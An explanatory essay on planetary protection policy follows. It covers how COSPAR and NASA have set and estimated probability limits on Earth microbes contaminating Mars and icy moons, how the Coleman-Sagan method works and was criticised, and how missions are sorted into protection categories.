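The risks of missions to the same planet are not fully independent, because they all depend on the same conditions there. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that Mars has places where Earth microbes thrive and, if it does, each mission has a one in 100 chance of contaminating them. Each mission's overall chance of contaminating them is then one in 10,000. Over 100 missions, the chance of at least one contamination is 0.63%, a little less than the formula gives. But if Mars does have such places, that chance is 63%. The early missions would give little warning of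 this, because nobody would probably notice the contamination.

Individual missions can also differ from the average. Sagan and colleagues pointed out that their figures were averages over a long programme, and that the first landings called for more caution because they were more likely to crash.

Dividing a total among countries raises another problem, because one country may already have used more than its share. In *Planetary Contamination II*, Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) compared planetary contamination to fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests. They argued that if Soviet spacecraft had already carried microbes to Mars, the United States might spend a great deal on sterilisation without much reducing the chance of contamination. They wanted COSPAR to estimate how many living organisms had already arrived and how many more the Soviet programme was likely to deliver.

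Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg thought the possibility that Mars was already contaminated did not justify contaminating it further, because quarantine aims to prevent the first infection. They wrote that one person throwing a lighted match into a dry forest does not entitle the next to throw in a handful, since the first match may have gone out. Possible contamination does make protecting Mars less worthwhile, but only in proportion to its probability. If that probability were 10%, keeping the next lander clean would still be worth 90% as much. They suggested that giving the Soviet Union batteries that could withstand sterilisation would do more good than allowing as many microbes on US spacecraft as on Soviet ones.

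### The cost of a stricter limit

Steg and Cornell compared the harm from contamination with the harm from losing data. They assumed that the date astronauts reached Mars would depend on politics and money, so any delay for better sterilisation would leave time for fewer robotic missions before then. They valued everything that 30 missions could learn at 100 units, and counted contaminating the planet as a loss of 100 units.

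Suppose the earliest missions provide the most valuable information. Cutting the chance of an organism being aboard from one in 100 to one in 10,000, if it causes no delay, reduces the expected loss only from 19.36 to 19.00 units, because most of the loss comes from ordinary mission failures. If the improvement means losing one mission, the expected loss rises to 39.28 units. Steg and Cornell concluded that the limit might be too strict if meeting it delayed the programme.

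Their conclusion depends heavily on how bad they thought contamination would be. If all missions are equally valuable, giving up one mission to reduce the probability of contamination from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 is worthwhile only if contamination is at least about 99 times as bad as losing all the information from the programme. Someone who considers an uncontaminated Mars irreplaceable could accept that figure but would have to defend it.

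The recent costs of planetary protection have been modest. *Towards Crewed Missions* (Blizovsky 2026, in Hebrew) cites a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5% of the cost of the agency's Rosalind Franklin Mars rover mission and less than 1% of the cost of an earlier orbiter. The estimate covers staff, equipment, design and operations. It excludes the value of any science lost through delay, which was Steg and Cornell's concern.

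### What "one in 10,000" refers to

In 1984, COSPAR stopped basing its policy on a calculated probability of contamination, but the current version still contains several numerical limits. Proposals in 2026 would add more.

| Rule | Limit | Event | Unit and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSPAR, 1964 | 1 in 10,000 | A living organism is aboard | Each lander |
| National Academies on COSPAR's 1969 limit | 1 in 1,000 | Earth organisms contaminate a planet | All missions, during the period of biological exploration |
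| COSPAR, 2026, general limit | 1 in 1,000 | Earth organisms contaminate a planetary body | Unit not stated, at least 50 years after arrival |
| COSPAR, 2026, note on Mars landers | 1 in 10,000 | "Suitable growth conditions" | Neither stated |
| COSPAR, 2026, launch vehicles | 1 in 10,000 | Any part of the launch vehicle hits Mars | Each mission, 50 years from launch |
| COSPAR, 2026, icy worlds | 1 in 10,000 | A living organism reaches a place warm enough for growth | Each mission, 1,000 years |
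| COSPAR panel's Mars update, as Cowing reported it | 1 in 10,000 | A "contamination event" | Each mission, 50 years |
| NASA directive, as Cowing reprinted it | 1 in 10,000 | A mission exposes a world to Earth life that could survive and multiply | Each mission, period not stated |

A limit on the chance of carrying a living organism is much stricter than the same limit on the chance of contamination. Suppose a lander has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism, and any organism aboard will get out. With Sagan and Coleman's one in 100 chance of growth, the lander's chance of contaminating Mars is one in a million. A rule that accepts a one in 10,000 chance of contamination is a hundred times looser.

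The note on Mars landers is harder to interpret. COSPAR says its limits on spores, which engineers can count, evolved from an attempt to establish a one in 10,000 probability of suitable growth conditions. But cleaning a spacecraft does not change whether Mars has such conditions. The figure might serve as one step in a longer calculation, but it is not the probability that a mission will contaminate Mars.

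For icy worlds, such as Jupiter's moon Europa, the limit applies to the chance that a living organism reaches anywhere warmer than −28 °C, the lowest temperature at which COSPAR assumes Earth life can multiply. The organism does not have to grow, so this limit is also stricter than one on contamination. The general limit of one in 1,000 does not specify whether it applies to a whole programme or to each mission. If it applies to a whole programme, the total allowed is the same as in 1969. If it applies to each mission, 50 missions could bring the chance of contamination to nearly 5%.

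### Protection with an end date

In 1964 COSPAR's advisers wanted the United Nations to declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", where biological research would take priority over everything else until information from space justified a change. The Florence group put biology first because biological experiments would rarely spoil later measurements of rocks or weather, but an unsterilised weather station could spoil the search for life. Once that search was complete, the main reason for the restrictions would be gone.

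This set a condition for ending protection, but planners needed a definite amount of exploration to calculate a probability. According to the National Academies, some counted missions or experiments, as Sagan and Coleman had done, while others counted years. The Florence group had a decade in mind, which in 1969 became a 20-year period from 1968 to 1988. Another study, in 1967, projected 64 flights to Mars by 2000, after which astronauts would take over.

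For Mars, COSPAR now sets the period at 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft. A lander launched in 2020 has to meet its limit until 2070, and one launched in 2030 until 2080, so the planet as a whole stays protected as long as agencies keep launching missions. This departs from the dates set in the 1960s but fits the original condition, because the search for life on Mars isn't finished.

A fixed period also leaves out harm that comes after it ends. If microbes in the wreckage of Mars Polar Lander survived in the polar ice until the planet's tilt changed, they could begin to grow thousands of years from now, long after a 50-year limit had passed.

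COSPAR protects icy worlds for 1,000 years, starting at the beginning of this century. The length of this period can decide how strictly COSPAR treats a mission. Planners of the European mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede calculated that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for Earth life. This helped to justify putting the mission in a less demanding category. If the period had been 10,000 years, the same calculation would not have been enough.

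### NASA's directive and COSPAR's Mars update

In a September 2026 directive, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman ordered an immediate return to what he called the original limit of one in 10,000 per mission. He wanted NASA to rely less on detailed cleaning rules and more on models of how microbes might escape, travel and survive. According to the text Cowing reprinted, COSPAR had simply set its threshold at what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s.

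The papers from the 1960s do not support this. The Florence group derived its figure from the risk it would accept over about a decade of exploration and from estimates of how spacecraft and microbes would behave. It derived the limit on accidental crashes in the same way, and engineers could meet that limit by steering accurately, without heating anything. Nothing about dry heat sets the limit at one in 10,000 either. Engineers assumed that each further interval of heating would kill 90% of the remaining spores, and Schalkowsky and colleagues put that interval at 0.3 to 5 hours, depending on where the spores were. On that assumption, a limit ten times stricter would have required up to about five more hours of heating, although longer heating could damage equipment.

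Practicality played some part. The Florence group considered its limits "attainable by known means", and Levinthal and colleagues recommended dry heat in 1968 partly because they thought engineers could show that it met the limit. The group's members may also have had practicality in mind when they chose their estimates. But the surviving reasoning starts with an acceptable risk, then derives a limit from it, and only then turns to the method for meeting that limit.

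The directive also describes the original limit as a one in 10,000 chance of exposing a world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. The 1964 limit was much stricter because it applied to the chance of having any living organism aboard. Isaacman's figure is closer to the allowance NASA later gave each Viking launch.

Isaacman then says that NASA's objective is to "further reduce this threshold", based on current science, reliability data and the agency's goals. Taken literally, this means a stricter limit, such as a probability of one in 100,000, and Blizovsky reads it that way. But the directive presents the existing rules as a burden from a different era and aims to let NASA explore faster, so Isaacman may instead have meant that he wanted to require less of missions.

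Missions looking for life in their target regions would keep their existing requirements. Those requirements protect a mission's instruments from microbes it carries, but not from microbes left by earlier missions. Later searches would therefore depend on whether the earlier missions had kept to the limit of one in 10,000.

Isaacman also writes that NASA is operating "at the close of the original 50-year PBE", the period of biological exploration. Under COSPAR's current definition, the period restarts with every launch. If NASA decided that the period had ended for good, a limit on contamination during it would no longer restrict anything.

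The Mars update that COSPAR's panel endorsed the same month would require a mission that chose the modelling route to show that the probability of a contamination event was no more than one in 10,000 over 50 years, Cowing reported. It states the unit and the period more clearly than the directive does, but it sets no total for all missions. Ten missions at the limit would bring the overall chance to one in 1,000, and a company that sent 100 landers could bring it to 1% by itself.

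The report from the NASA team that met in Cleveland in October was also to include new ranges for the probability of contamination on Mars and the reasons for them, according to *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026). Isaacman had asked for recommendations by December 2026 on implementing the directive, and there was no sign of a published version early that month.

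## Estimating a probability before anything has happened

Nobody has ever observed a spacecraft contaminating Mars, so mission planners cannot calculate the probability from past cases. To show that a mission meets a probability limit, they break contamination into steps, estimate the chance of each one and multiply the estimates. Engineers call this the Coleman-Sagan method, after the two scientists whose calculation was the basis for COSPAR's 1964 limits.

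### The Coleman-Sagan formula

Before a microbe can contaminate a planet, it has to survive the flight and the arrival, reach a place where it could live, and multiply there. The method starts with the number of living microbes aboard at launch and multiplies it by the chance of getting through each step. The probabilities in this example are invented, but 300,000 is the number of surface spores that COSPAR allows on an ordinary Mars lander.

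| Factor | Value | Where planners get it |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes aboard at launch | 300,000 | Engineers swab the spacecraft, count the spores that grow and estimate the rest |
| Chance of surviving the cruise | 0.1 | Laboratory tests in vacuum, heat, cold and radiation |
| Chance of surviving arrival and getting out of the hardware | 0.001 | Engineering models of landings and crashes, and tests of how fast ultraviolet light kills microbes |
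| Chance of reaching a habitable place | 0.0001 | Maps of the planet and models of how wind or water moves material |
| Chance of growing there | 0.001 | Expert judgement, after comparing local conditions with the limits of known life |

On these figures, 30,000 microbes survive the cruise and 30 survive the arrival. The expected number that reach a habitable place is 0.003, and the expected number that grow is 0.000003, or three in a million. An expected number this far below one approximates the probability that any microbe grows, so the mission easily meets a limit of one in 10,000.

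If the true chance of growth is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the estimate was 100 times too low. The real probability of contamination is then three in 10,000, and the same spacecraft fails the requirement. Engineers would have to cut the number of microbes aboard to 100,000 to meet it. How clean a spacecraft has to be therefore depends partly on the growth estimate.

For an orbiter, the formula includes the chance of a crash. Many versions also merge the last two steps, so that the "probability of growth" means the chance that a microbe released on the planet multiplies there. In *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the National Academies judged that planners could estimate the chance of accidental impact from crash records and the chance of release from engineering models. With enough data on hardy microbes, planners could also estimate survival in flight fairly well. But the National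 Academies found little scientific basis for any estimate of growth.

### How the growth estimate for Mars fell

Official and expert estimates of the probability of growth changed enormously in 14 years:

| Date | Source | Probability of growth on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | Sagan and Coleman | 1 in 100 |
| 1970 | Space Science Board | 3 in a billion |
| Early 1970s | NASA, for Viking | 1 in a million |
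| 1978 | Space Science Board, top 6 cm of soil away from the poles | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 1978 | Space Science Board, deeper soil away from the poles | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 1978 | Space Science Board, polar caps | Less than 1 in 10 million |

In 1967 Sagan and colleagues thought the estimate then in use might be too low, because a well-planned programme would send landers to the warmest and wettest places it could find. Conditions there mattered more than the average conditions on Mars.

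The Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academies, reached a much lower figure three years later. The National Academies' *Excerpts from the 1978 Report* lists the conditions that the board thought even the hardiest microbe would need, all at about the same time, including a temperature of at least 0 °C for half an hour a day, nearly pure water, nutrients, shelter from ultraviolet light and an absence of poisons. The board's best estimate was three in a billion. It put the chance that the true value exceeded one in 10,000 at less than one in 1,000.

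NASA used a probability of one in a million for Viking, over 300 times the board's best estimate. This meant sterilising the whole lander with heat, but not the orbiter. The small chance that the true probability was much higher was a good reason for caution. If that chance was close to one in 1,000, it alone would have raised the average probability to at least one in 10 million, more than 30 times the best estimate.

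The Viking landers found strong oxidants in the soil and no detectable organic compounds. A committee of the board concluded that nothing from Earth could grow near the surface between the polar caps. It knew of no quantitative basis for turning "extremely low" into a number, but COSPAR's rules needed one, so it "reluctantly" multiplied six guesses:

- one in 100 that there was suitable liquid water
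- one in 10 that the microbe could survive repeated freezing and thawing
- one in 10 that it would avoid lethal ultraviolet light
- one in 100 that there were suitable organic compounds
- one in 1,000 that there were no powerful oxidants
- one in 10 that the microbe could live without oxygen

Multiplying these guesses gives one in 10 billion. The committee treated most of them as upper limits, but two of them depend on each other. Oxidants destroy organic compounds, and the committee took the absence of those compounds as evidence of how powerful the oxidants were. A sheltered spot without oxidants would therefore be more likely to contain organic compounds. If the two conditions always occurred together, the product would be one in 100 million, a hundred times higher.

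From these guesses, the committee concluded that NASA could lower the unsterilised Viking orbiters to within 300 km of the surface, and that later landers away from the poles would generally not need a final heat treatment. But Viking had sampled a few square metres at two sites, and its biological experiments used soil from no deeper than about 6 cm. The estimates for deeper soil and the polar caps relied much more on inference.

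By 1992 another group of advisers wanted to abandon such calculations. In the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, they used an example to show how little the results meant. They put the chance that any given microbe would reach Mars and grow at about one in 100 trillion, so a lander could carry 100 billion microbes and still meet a limit of one in 1,000. They still made a judgement about probability, though without a number, when they called the probability of growth "so small as to be of no consequence". They also wanted agencies to clean every lander, mainly because microbes that never grew could mislead instruments looking for life.

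The National Research Council later found that estimates had varied by a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978. Most of the fall in the best estimate came before Viking. It had dropped by a factor of about three million before any lander worked on Mars, and the 1978 figure for the surface was only about 30 times lower than the 1970 one. Flybys had taught scientists something about the planet in the meantime, but much of the range came from differences in judgement and in how cautious people meant to be.

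Research on microbes has tended to raise estimates of the probability of growth on Mars, while research on the planet itself has lowered them. The 1970 board assumed that growth needed at least 0 °C. The 1978 committee accepted −15 °C and thought growth at lower temperatures extremely unlikely. COSPAR now uses −28 °C, which includes a safety margin. The threshold for available water has also fallen, from 0.95 in 1970 to 0.5 now, on a scale where pure water is 1. Estimates could rise again if someone found a wetter part of Mars or an organism that tolerates still harsher conditions.

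### Replacing one average with three routes

A single growth estimate also hides differences between microbes. North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, criticised NASA for asking experts about a randomly selected organism without saying how it would reach the Martian environment. A microbe pushed into the soil is sheltered from ultraviolet light, but one that leaves the spacecraft in a dust storm must survive the storm.

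A four-part model of the Viking lander covered the microbes aboard, their release, their transport and their reproduction. It included three routes by which the microbes could leave the spacecraft.

| Route | Expected number released | Chance that each one grows | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed into the soil | 0.045 | 28 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| Shaken off the surface | 0.11 | 5.3 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
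| Released as wind and dust wear away the hardware | 14.9 | 0.28 in a million | 4.2 in a million |

The total probability is about six in a million per lander, a sixteenth of NASA's limit. Erosion accounts for about 70% of it, even though a microbe released that way is 100 times less likely to grow than one pushed into the soil. An expert who had pictured a microbe in the soil and applied its chance of growth to all 15 microbes would have estimated about four in 10,000, which is above NASA's limit.

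North and colleagues then tested how far new information might move their estimate by treating 16 of the inputs as uncertain. They found a 50% chance that the estimate would fall below one in a million and a chance of a few per cent that it would exceed the limit. If "a few per cent" means 3%, those cases alone contribute at least three in a million to the average risk, half the headline estimate. Reviewers of such a model should spend most of their effort on the unlikely input values that would make the mission dangerous, because these can matter more than the typical ones.

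### The case against multiplying

After COSPAR dropped calculated probabilities for Mars in 1984, missions to the icy moons of the outer planets continued to use the Coleman-Sagan method. In 2000 a National Research Council committee applied it to Jupiter's moon Europa, with seven factors and separate calculations for four classes of microbe. Its worked example gave a probability of 3.8 in 100,000, which met the limit of one in 10,000 by a factor of less than three.

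In 2012 another committee, asked to improve the factors, found no defensible way to do it. According to the National Academies, the committee thought nobody could estimate most of them to within even a few orders of magnitude. Microbiologists had grown less than 1% of the kinds of single-celled organism found in nature, so even the estimate of how many organisms were aboard at launch could be far off.

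Multiplying uncertain factors makes the result more uncertain than any of them. If four estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, and their errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 100. If all four are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

The committee's other objection was that the factors depend on one another. Suppose 1% of microbes survive radiation on the way to Europa and 1% survive the radiation around it. Multiplying gives one survivor in 10,000. But if the same hardy 1% survive both, one in 100 survives, and multiplying understates the danger a hundredfold.

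Ignoring dependence can also make the danger look greater than it is. Imagine that 1,000 microbes survive aboard a spacecraft that has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing where material sinks to the ocean. Because the microbes travel together, the chance that any reach the ocean is at most one in 10,000. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected 0.1 microbes in the ocean, which could be mistaken for a 10% chance of contamination.

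The committee recommended against multiplying unless data clearly established every factor's value, variation and independence. In place of the formula it proposed seven yes-or-no questions, which the National Academies summarise. Do current data indicate that:

1. the destination lacks liquid water?
2. it lacks an element that Earth life needs?
3. its physical conditions are beyond the known limits of life?
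4. it lacks a usable source of chemical energy?
5. the spacecraft has less than a one in 10,000 chance of touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years?
6. a lack of complex nutrients would stop microbes weakened by radiation and drying from surviving?
7. heating the spacecraft at 60 °C for five hours would eliminate every kind of microbe that could multiply there?

A single "yes" would exempt a mission from stricter measures, although every mission would still need routine cleaning. If no answer were "yes", planners would have to heat the entire spacecraft above 110 °C for 30 hours, or they might have to redesign or cancel the mission.

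This approach makes each judgement easier to inspect and stops planners from combining several weak reasons for confidence into an impressively small number. It still relies on judgements of probability, because the fifth question includes a probability estimate and the others depend on how sure scientists must be before they answer "yes". Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a mission really could contaminate a moon and each of the seven questions has an independent 1% chance of wrongly producing a "yes". The chance of at least one wrong "yes" is about 7%, and one is enough to let the mission through.

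### Why COSPAR kept probabilities for icy worlds

COSPAR uses yes-or-no questions for samples returning from small bodies and icy worlds, but it kept a numerical limit for spacecraft going there. The 2012 committee acknowledged that a limit stated as a probability requires some test or analysis to show that a mission meets it. COSPAR's 2026 rules address part of the committee's criticism by splitting the calculation into two stages, so many missions never have to use the least reliable factors.

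The rules follow proposals in *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). In the first stage, planners estimate the probability that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28 °C within the 1,000-year period. This depends on how likely the spacecraft is to hit the moon, or another moon of interest nearby, and how long the ice would take to carry wreckage somewhere that warm. Planners must assume the worst-case crash angle and speed. If the probability is below one in 10,000, the mission can go into a less demanding category, and planners do not have to estimate how many microbes would survive.

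Otherwise, planners go on to the second stage and estimate the probability that a living organism will reach such a place. They now account for the microbes aboard at launch and their chances of surviving the cruise, the radiation near the moon, the crash and the journey through the ice.

Suppose an orbiter has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing, and a crash has a one in 50 chance of carrying wreckage to warm ice in time. The combined probability is two in 100,000, and the mission passes at the first stage. If the second chance is one in five instead, the combined probability is two in 10,000, and the mission fails at that stage. To pass at the second stage, planners must show that the chance of even one microbe surviving the whole journey is less than half. This calculation counts the crash once for the whole spacecraft instead of once for each microbe, which avoids the overestimate described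 above.

The first stage relies mainly on geology and navigation, and the 2012 committee regarded the chance of hitting an active area as the best-supported factor in the old formula. But COSPAR expects missions to Europa and to Saturn's moon Enceladus will rarely pass this stage, because both moons may have water near the surface. Those missions must use the second stage, which separately lists survival during the cruise and survival near the moon, two factors that the committee had criticised. COSPAR asks planners to use conservative values where they know little. Because the limit covers arrival and not growth, planners can leave out the chance of growth, the least-known factor, but they must then treat every arrival as a contamination. The committee had warned that this assumption could make the rules needlessly strict.

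NASA also tries to divide the estimates between two groups. *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026), a set of slides for COSPAR's panel, makes a mission's engineers responsible for estimating what they control, such as reliability, the flight path and cleaning. Scientists outside the project estimate how ice moves and whether microbes survive and multiply in it. This makes it harder for a team that is short of time or money to choose a convenient scientific estimate, though it does not make the scientific estimates more accurate.

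### When the analysis itself is wrong

All these methods estimate risk on the assumption that the analysis is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that for very small probabilities this assumption can be the weakest part of the estimate. An analysis may rest on a false theory, leave out a route to failure or contain a simple mistake in arithmetic. The full probability of a disaster is

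P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

For the mission with a calculated risk of three in a million, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance of contamination. The second part of the sum is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is more than 30 times the calculated risk. The total is about 1.03 in 10,000, so a mission that seemed to pass easily now narrowly fails. Even if a refined calculation put the risk at one in a billion, the total would barely change.

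Serious flaws do occur in careful work. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The lithium reacted, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands. Sagan and Coleman's mistake with logarithms is an example from planetary protection. After listing ways in which a spacecraft might break up on Mars, Sagan and colleagues acknowledged that there could be others they had "not been clever enough to think of". They also reported an experiment near Earth in which microbes survived sunlight for much longer than calculations for single cells predicted, because microbes tend to clump together and the outer ones shield the rest.

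The most obvious objection is that the 10% has no better basis than the numbers it is supposed to correct. If it were 0.1%, the second part of the sum would be one in a million, and the original calculation would matter more again. The figure should be the probability an informed person would give using everything they know except the analysis. Given how hostile the surface is, 10% looks much too high for a lander on dry, open ground, but it is harder to dismiss for a drill entering liquid water.

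A flawed analysis can also exaggerate a risk, as the earliest growth estimates for Mars may have done. But when the calculated risk is very small, it can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If it is three in a million, correcting an exaggeration can lower it by at most three in a million, while correcting an underestimate could raise it by thousands of times that amount.

Critics can also object that the argument seems to rule out ever showing that a risk is well below one in 10,000. People do know of many risks that small, but often from long records of past events, which a one-try deployment lacks. A second analysis can help. If two analyses each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, analyses often share assumptions, such as the conditions life can survive, and then the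 second adds much less.

The argument is most useful for choosing between precautions. Someone who doubts the analysis should prefer precautions that still work if it is wrong. Heating a lander kills microbes even if the growth estimate is wrong, whereas choosing a landing site because a model shows no water there gives little protection if the model is wrong. The same reasoning applies to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely, including one about an AI system.

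### The new estimates for Mars

One reason for NASA's return to calculated probabilities is that spore-counting rules do not suit its planned missions. Benardini and colleagues write that the current requirements are insufficient for robotic missions with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, missions that make supplies from Martian materials, and crewed missions.

The existing rules also rely on an unstated growth estimate. COSPAR allows an ordinary Mars lander 500,000 spores in total. If that limit is meant to keep the chance of contamination to one in 10,000, the rule implies that each counted spore has no more than about a one in five billion chance of causing contamination. A new model would at least let people challenge that assumption.

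The National Academies' Committee on Planetary Protection held a meeting in June 2026 to help NASA rank the factors that affect the release, survival and growth of microbes on Mars. *Limits of Terrestrial Life and the Probability of Growth on Mars* (Cowing, 2026) reports that these factors included cold, radiation, oxidants and shortages of water and nutrients, separately and in combination. Participants were also to identify the research needed for a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of a failure from the chain of events that would produce it.

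In August NASA (2026) invited outside experts to join M-FORCE, the team that met in Cleveland in October. NASA asked them to re-estimate the probabilities that microbes would be released on Mars, survive there and grow. It also asked them to use more than 60 years of data to review older models of the weather, the movement of material across the surface and the places where life might survive, and to judge how effective the cleaning methods inherited from Viking are. The assignment covered orbiters and ordinary landers, but not landers looking for life or missions to Special Regions.

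NASA expected the work to run from September to November and promised to publish the final report. Cowing reported in October that the findings would go to the Administrator first and to other scientists once approved. Nothing had appeared by early December, so it is not yet clear whether the team has narrowed the range of growth estimates or just chosen a new value within it.

One of its members, Una Nattermann, is first author on a proposal for measuring growth in the laboratory. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* covers microbes that a mission would carry on purpose, for example to make materials for a crew. The researchers expose a known strain to one Martian stress at a time, measure whether it survives and multiplies, and use the results to set an upper limit on its chance of growing after a leak. They tested two engineered organisms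 this way, with dry conditions and a lack of carbon as the stresses, and concluded that even large numbers of them would pose little risk.

This is a better basis for an estimate than asking experts about a random microbe, because the researchers know which organism they are testing and can repeat the test. If either stress alone stops a strain from growing, they do not need to multiply a long list of guesses. But the result holds only where that stress is present. A strain that cannot grow in dry soil might still grow in a damp pocket with a source of carbon, and someone would have to estimate separately how likely it was to reach one.

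## Sorting missions into categories

By the late 1970s, NASA's project teams were calculating the chance of contamination even when nobody doubted the answer. Scientific advisers had put the probability of growth on the outer planets below one in 100 trillion, only so that NASA could complete the required calculation. With that value, a spacecraft carrying 100 times the usual number of microbes would still have passed, according to *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981).

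The calculations also caused practical problems. A mission's share of the total probability depended on a forecast of how many others would fly, and COSPAR's assumption of 100 missions by 1988 looked far too high. Each new project had to negotiate its own values, and many would ask for waivers. The rules did not cover organic materials in the spacecraft, which could confuse a search for the chemistry of life. They also treated all samples brought to Earth alike, wherever they came from.

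Barengoltz and colleagues proposed sorting missions with four questions instead:

1. Will the mission return to Earth after touching another world? If so, it belongs in Category V.
2. Is any of its targets of biological interest? If not, it belongs in Category I.
3. Might a target have life of its own, or could contamination there seriously damage later research? If not, the mission belongs in Category II.
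4. Will the spacecraft touch that target on purpose? If not, it belongs in Category III, and if so, in Category IV.

In 1981 Mars was the only target that reached the fourth question. Two members of the group, Jack Barengoltz and Perry Stabekis, published a version of the scheme with Donald DeVincenzi of NASA in 1983. COSPAR adopted it in July 1984, keeping the five categories but not the proposal's list of which worlds belonged in each. In the decision, reproduced in *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017), COSPAR left those assignments to the "best multidisciplinary scientific advice".

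Under the new system, a team could tell roughly what it had to do once it had chosen a target and a mission type. Most teams only had to write reports. Scientists could recommend a precaution without first inventing a probability to justify it.

But COSPAR no longer had a running total, because the categories set the same requirements for the first Mars lander and the hundredth. The categories are also coarse. A lander on the driest plain on Mars and one just outside a damp area can face the same requirements, although the second is more likely to contaminate a habitable place.

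### The five categories today

The table summarises the categories in COSPAR's 2026 policy. A mission in Category V also has a category for its outward journey.

| Category | Target | Type of mission | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io and some asteroids | Any one-way mission | Almost none |
| II | The Moon, Venus, the giant planets and comets | Any one-way mission | A short plan, and reports that include where the spacecraft ends up |
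| III | Mars, and icy worlds by default | Flyby or orbiter | Clean assembly and a limit on the chance of a crash or of contamination |
| IV | Icy worlds by default | Lander | Clean assembly, removal of microbes and a limit on the chance of contamination |
| IVa | Mars | Lander that is not looking for living organisms | Clean assembly, a limit on spores and a list of organic materials |
| IVb | Mars | Lander that is looking for living organisms or collecting samples for Earth | As for IVa, with the whole lander or its sampling equipment almost sterile |
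| IVc | A Special Region on Mars | Any lander that reaches one | As for IVa, with the whole lander or the parts that touch the region almost sterile |
| V | Any other world | Return to Earth or the Moon | None on the return journey if scientists agree the target has no life, otherwise containment |

COSPAR separated Category IVa from IVb in 1994 and added IVc later. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) puts the Phoenix lander and the Mars 2020 rover in IVb. It puts the two Viking landers, which flew before the categories existed, in IVc.

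A place on Mars counts as a Special Region if its temperature is above −28 °C and its water activity (the measure of available water) is above 0.5 at the same time, which are COSPAR's limits for growth. The definition also covers any place with a high potential for living Martian organisms, but COSPAR does not yet know enough to identify one on those grounds. A spacecraft can create a Special Region too. For example, a hot power source buried in ice might melt a small pool around itself. COSPAR considers such cases individually.

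### Assigning three missions

**A Mars orbiter** belongs in Category III because Mars might have life and the spacecraft is not meant to touch the planet. Its team can comply by keeping the chance that any part hits Mars to no more than 1% for the first 20 years after launch and 5% for the following 30. The team can instead clean the orbiter to the standard for a Category IVa lander. COSPAR added this option in 1994, which suits teams that want to fly low, where the thin atmosphere will bring the orbiter down sooner.

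These limits apply to each orbiter separately. If ten orbiters each had a 5% chance of crashing, the chance that at least one crashed would be about 40%. The crash limits also cover spacecraft that only fly past Mars on their way elsewhere.

A Mars lander that drills into a Special Region falls in Category IVc, whether or not it is looking for life. If it lands inside the region, the whole lander must be almost sterile. If it lands on dry ground and reaches the region by driving or drilling, its team need only sterilise the parts that will touch the region, but must then keep those parts from picking up microbes on the way. A change of landing site can therefore change a mission's category even if the hardware stays the same.

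An orbiter of an icy moon starts in Category III. Its team can move it to Category II by passing the first-stage test, which requires a chance below one in 10,000 that any part of the spacecraft will reach somewhere warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years. The European mission to Ganymede had a strong case for Category II because wreckage there would take so long to reach warm ice. COSPAR also cites an analysis supporting Category II for Dragonfly, a NASA aircraft designed to explore Saturn's moon Titan. An orbiter of Europa would probably have to stay in Category III.

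### Who has to make the case

In 1981 Barengoltz and colleagues wanted to exempt most missions from requirements unless there was a particular reason for concern. COSPAR now does the opposite for icy worlds, where requirements apply by default. It defines icy worlds as nearly round bodies whose outer layer is mostly water ice, and lists 27 of them.

Before 2026, COSPAR's rules put only missions to Europa and Enceladus in the stricter classes. Missions to several other icy worlds fell into a provisional Category II that required extra analysis, which mission planners often found unclear and hard to apply. Now a mission stays in the stricter class unless its team can show that it is safe enough for Category II. This is the better default when a mistake would be permanent and scientists know little about a moon's interior. It need not prevent a first visit to a distant world, because a flyby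 team only has to show that its spacecraft is very unlikely to hit anything.

In 2024, Doran and colleagues proposed a stricter default, under which every sample from an icy world would count as a restricted Earth return and have to be contained. COSPAR instead asks six questions about samples from icy worlds and small bodies, such as whether most of the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water, or that similar material already reaches Earth naturally. A sample needs containment only if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain", so the mission's team can avoid containment by justifying a single "yes".

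People who want looser rules for Mars missions have to produce the evidence. *Planetary protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues, 2023) reports that a COSPAR subcommittee reviewed the rules for robotic missions and found neither enough new evidence nor enough agreement among scientists to change the limits on microbes. The subcommittee said researchers would first need to better understand how the hazards on the surface combine to kill microbes, how far contamination travels and where habitable conditions exist.

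### Why the test changed from liquid water to −28 °C

COSPAR's earlier rules for Europa and Enceladus were based on the presence of liquid water. Some very salty water stays liquid below −40 °C, but so little of it is available to living things that no known Earth organism could grow there. The rules would still have counted a spacecraft that reached such a brine as a danger.

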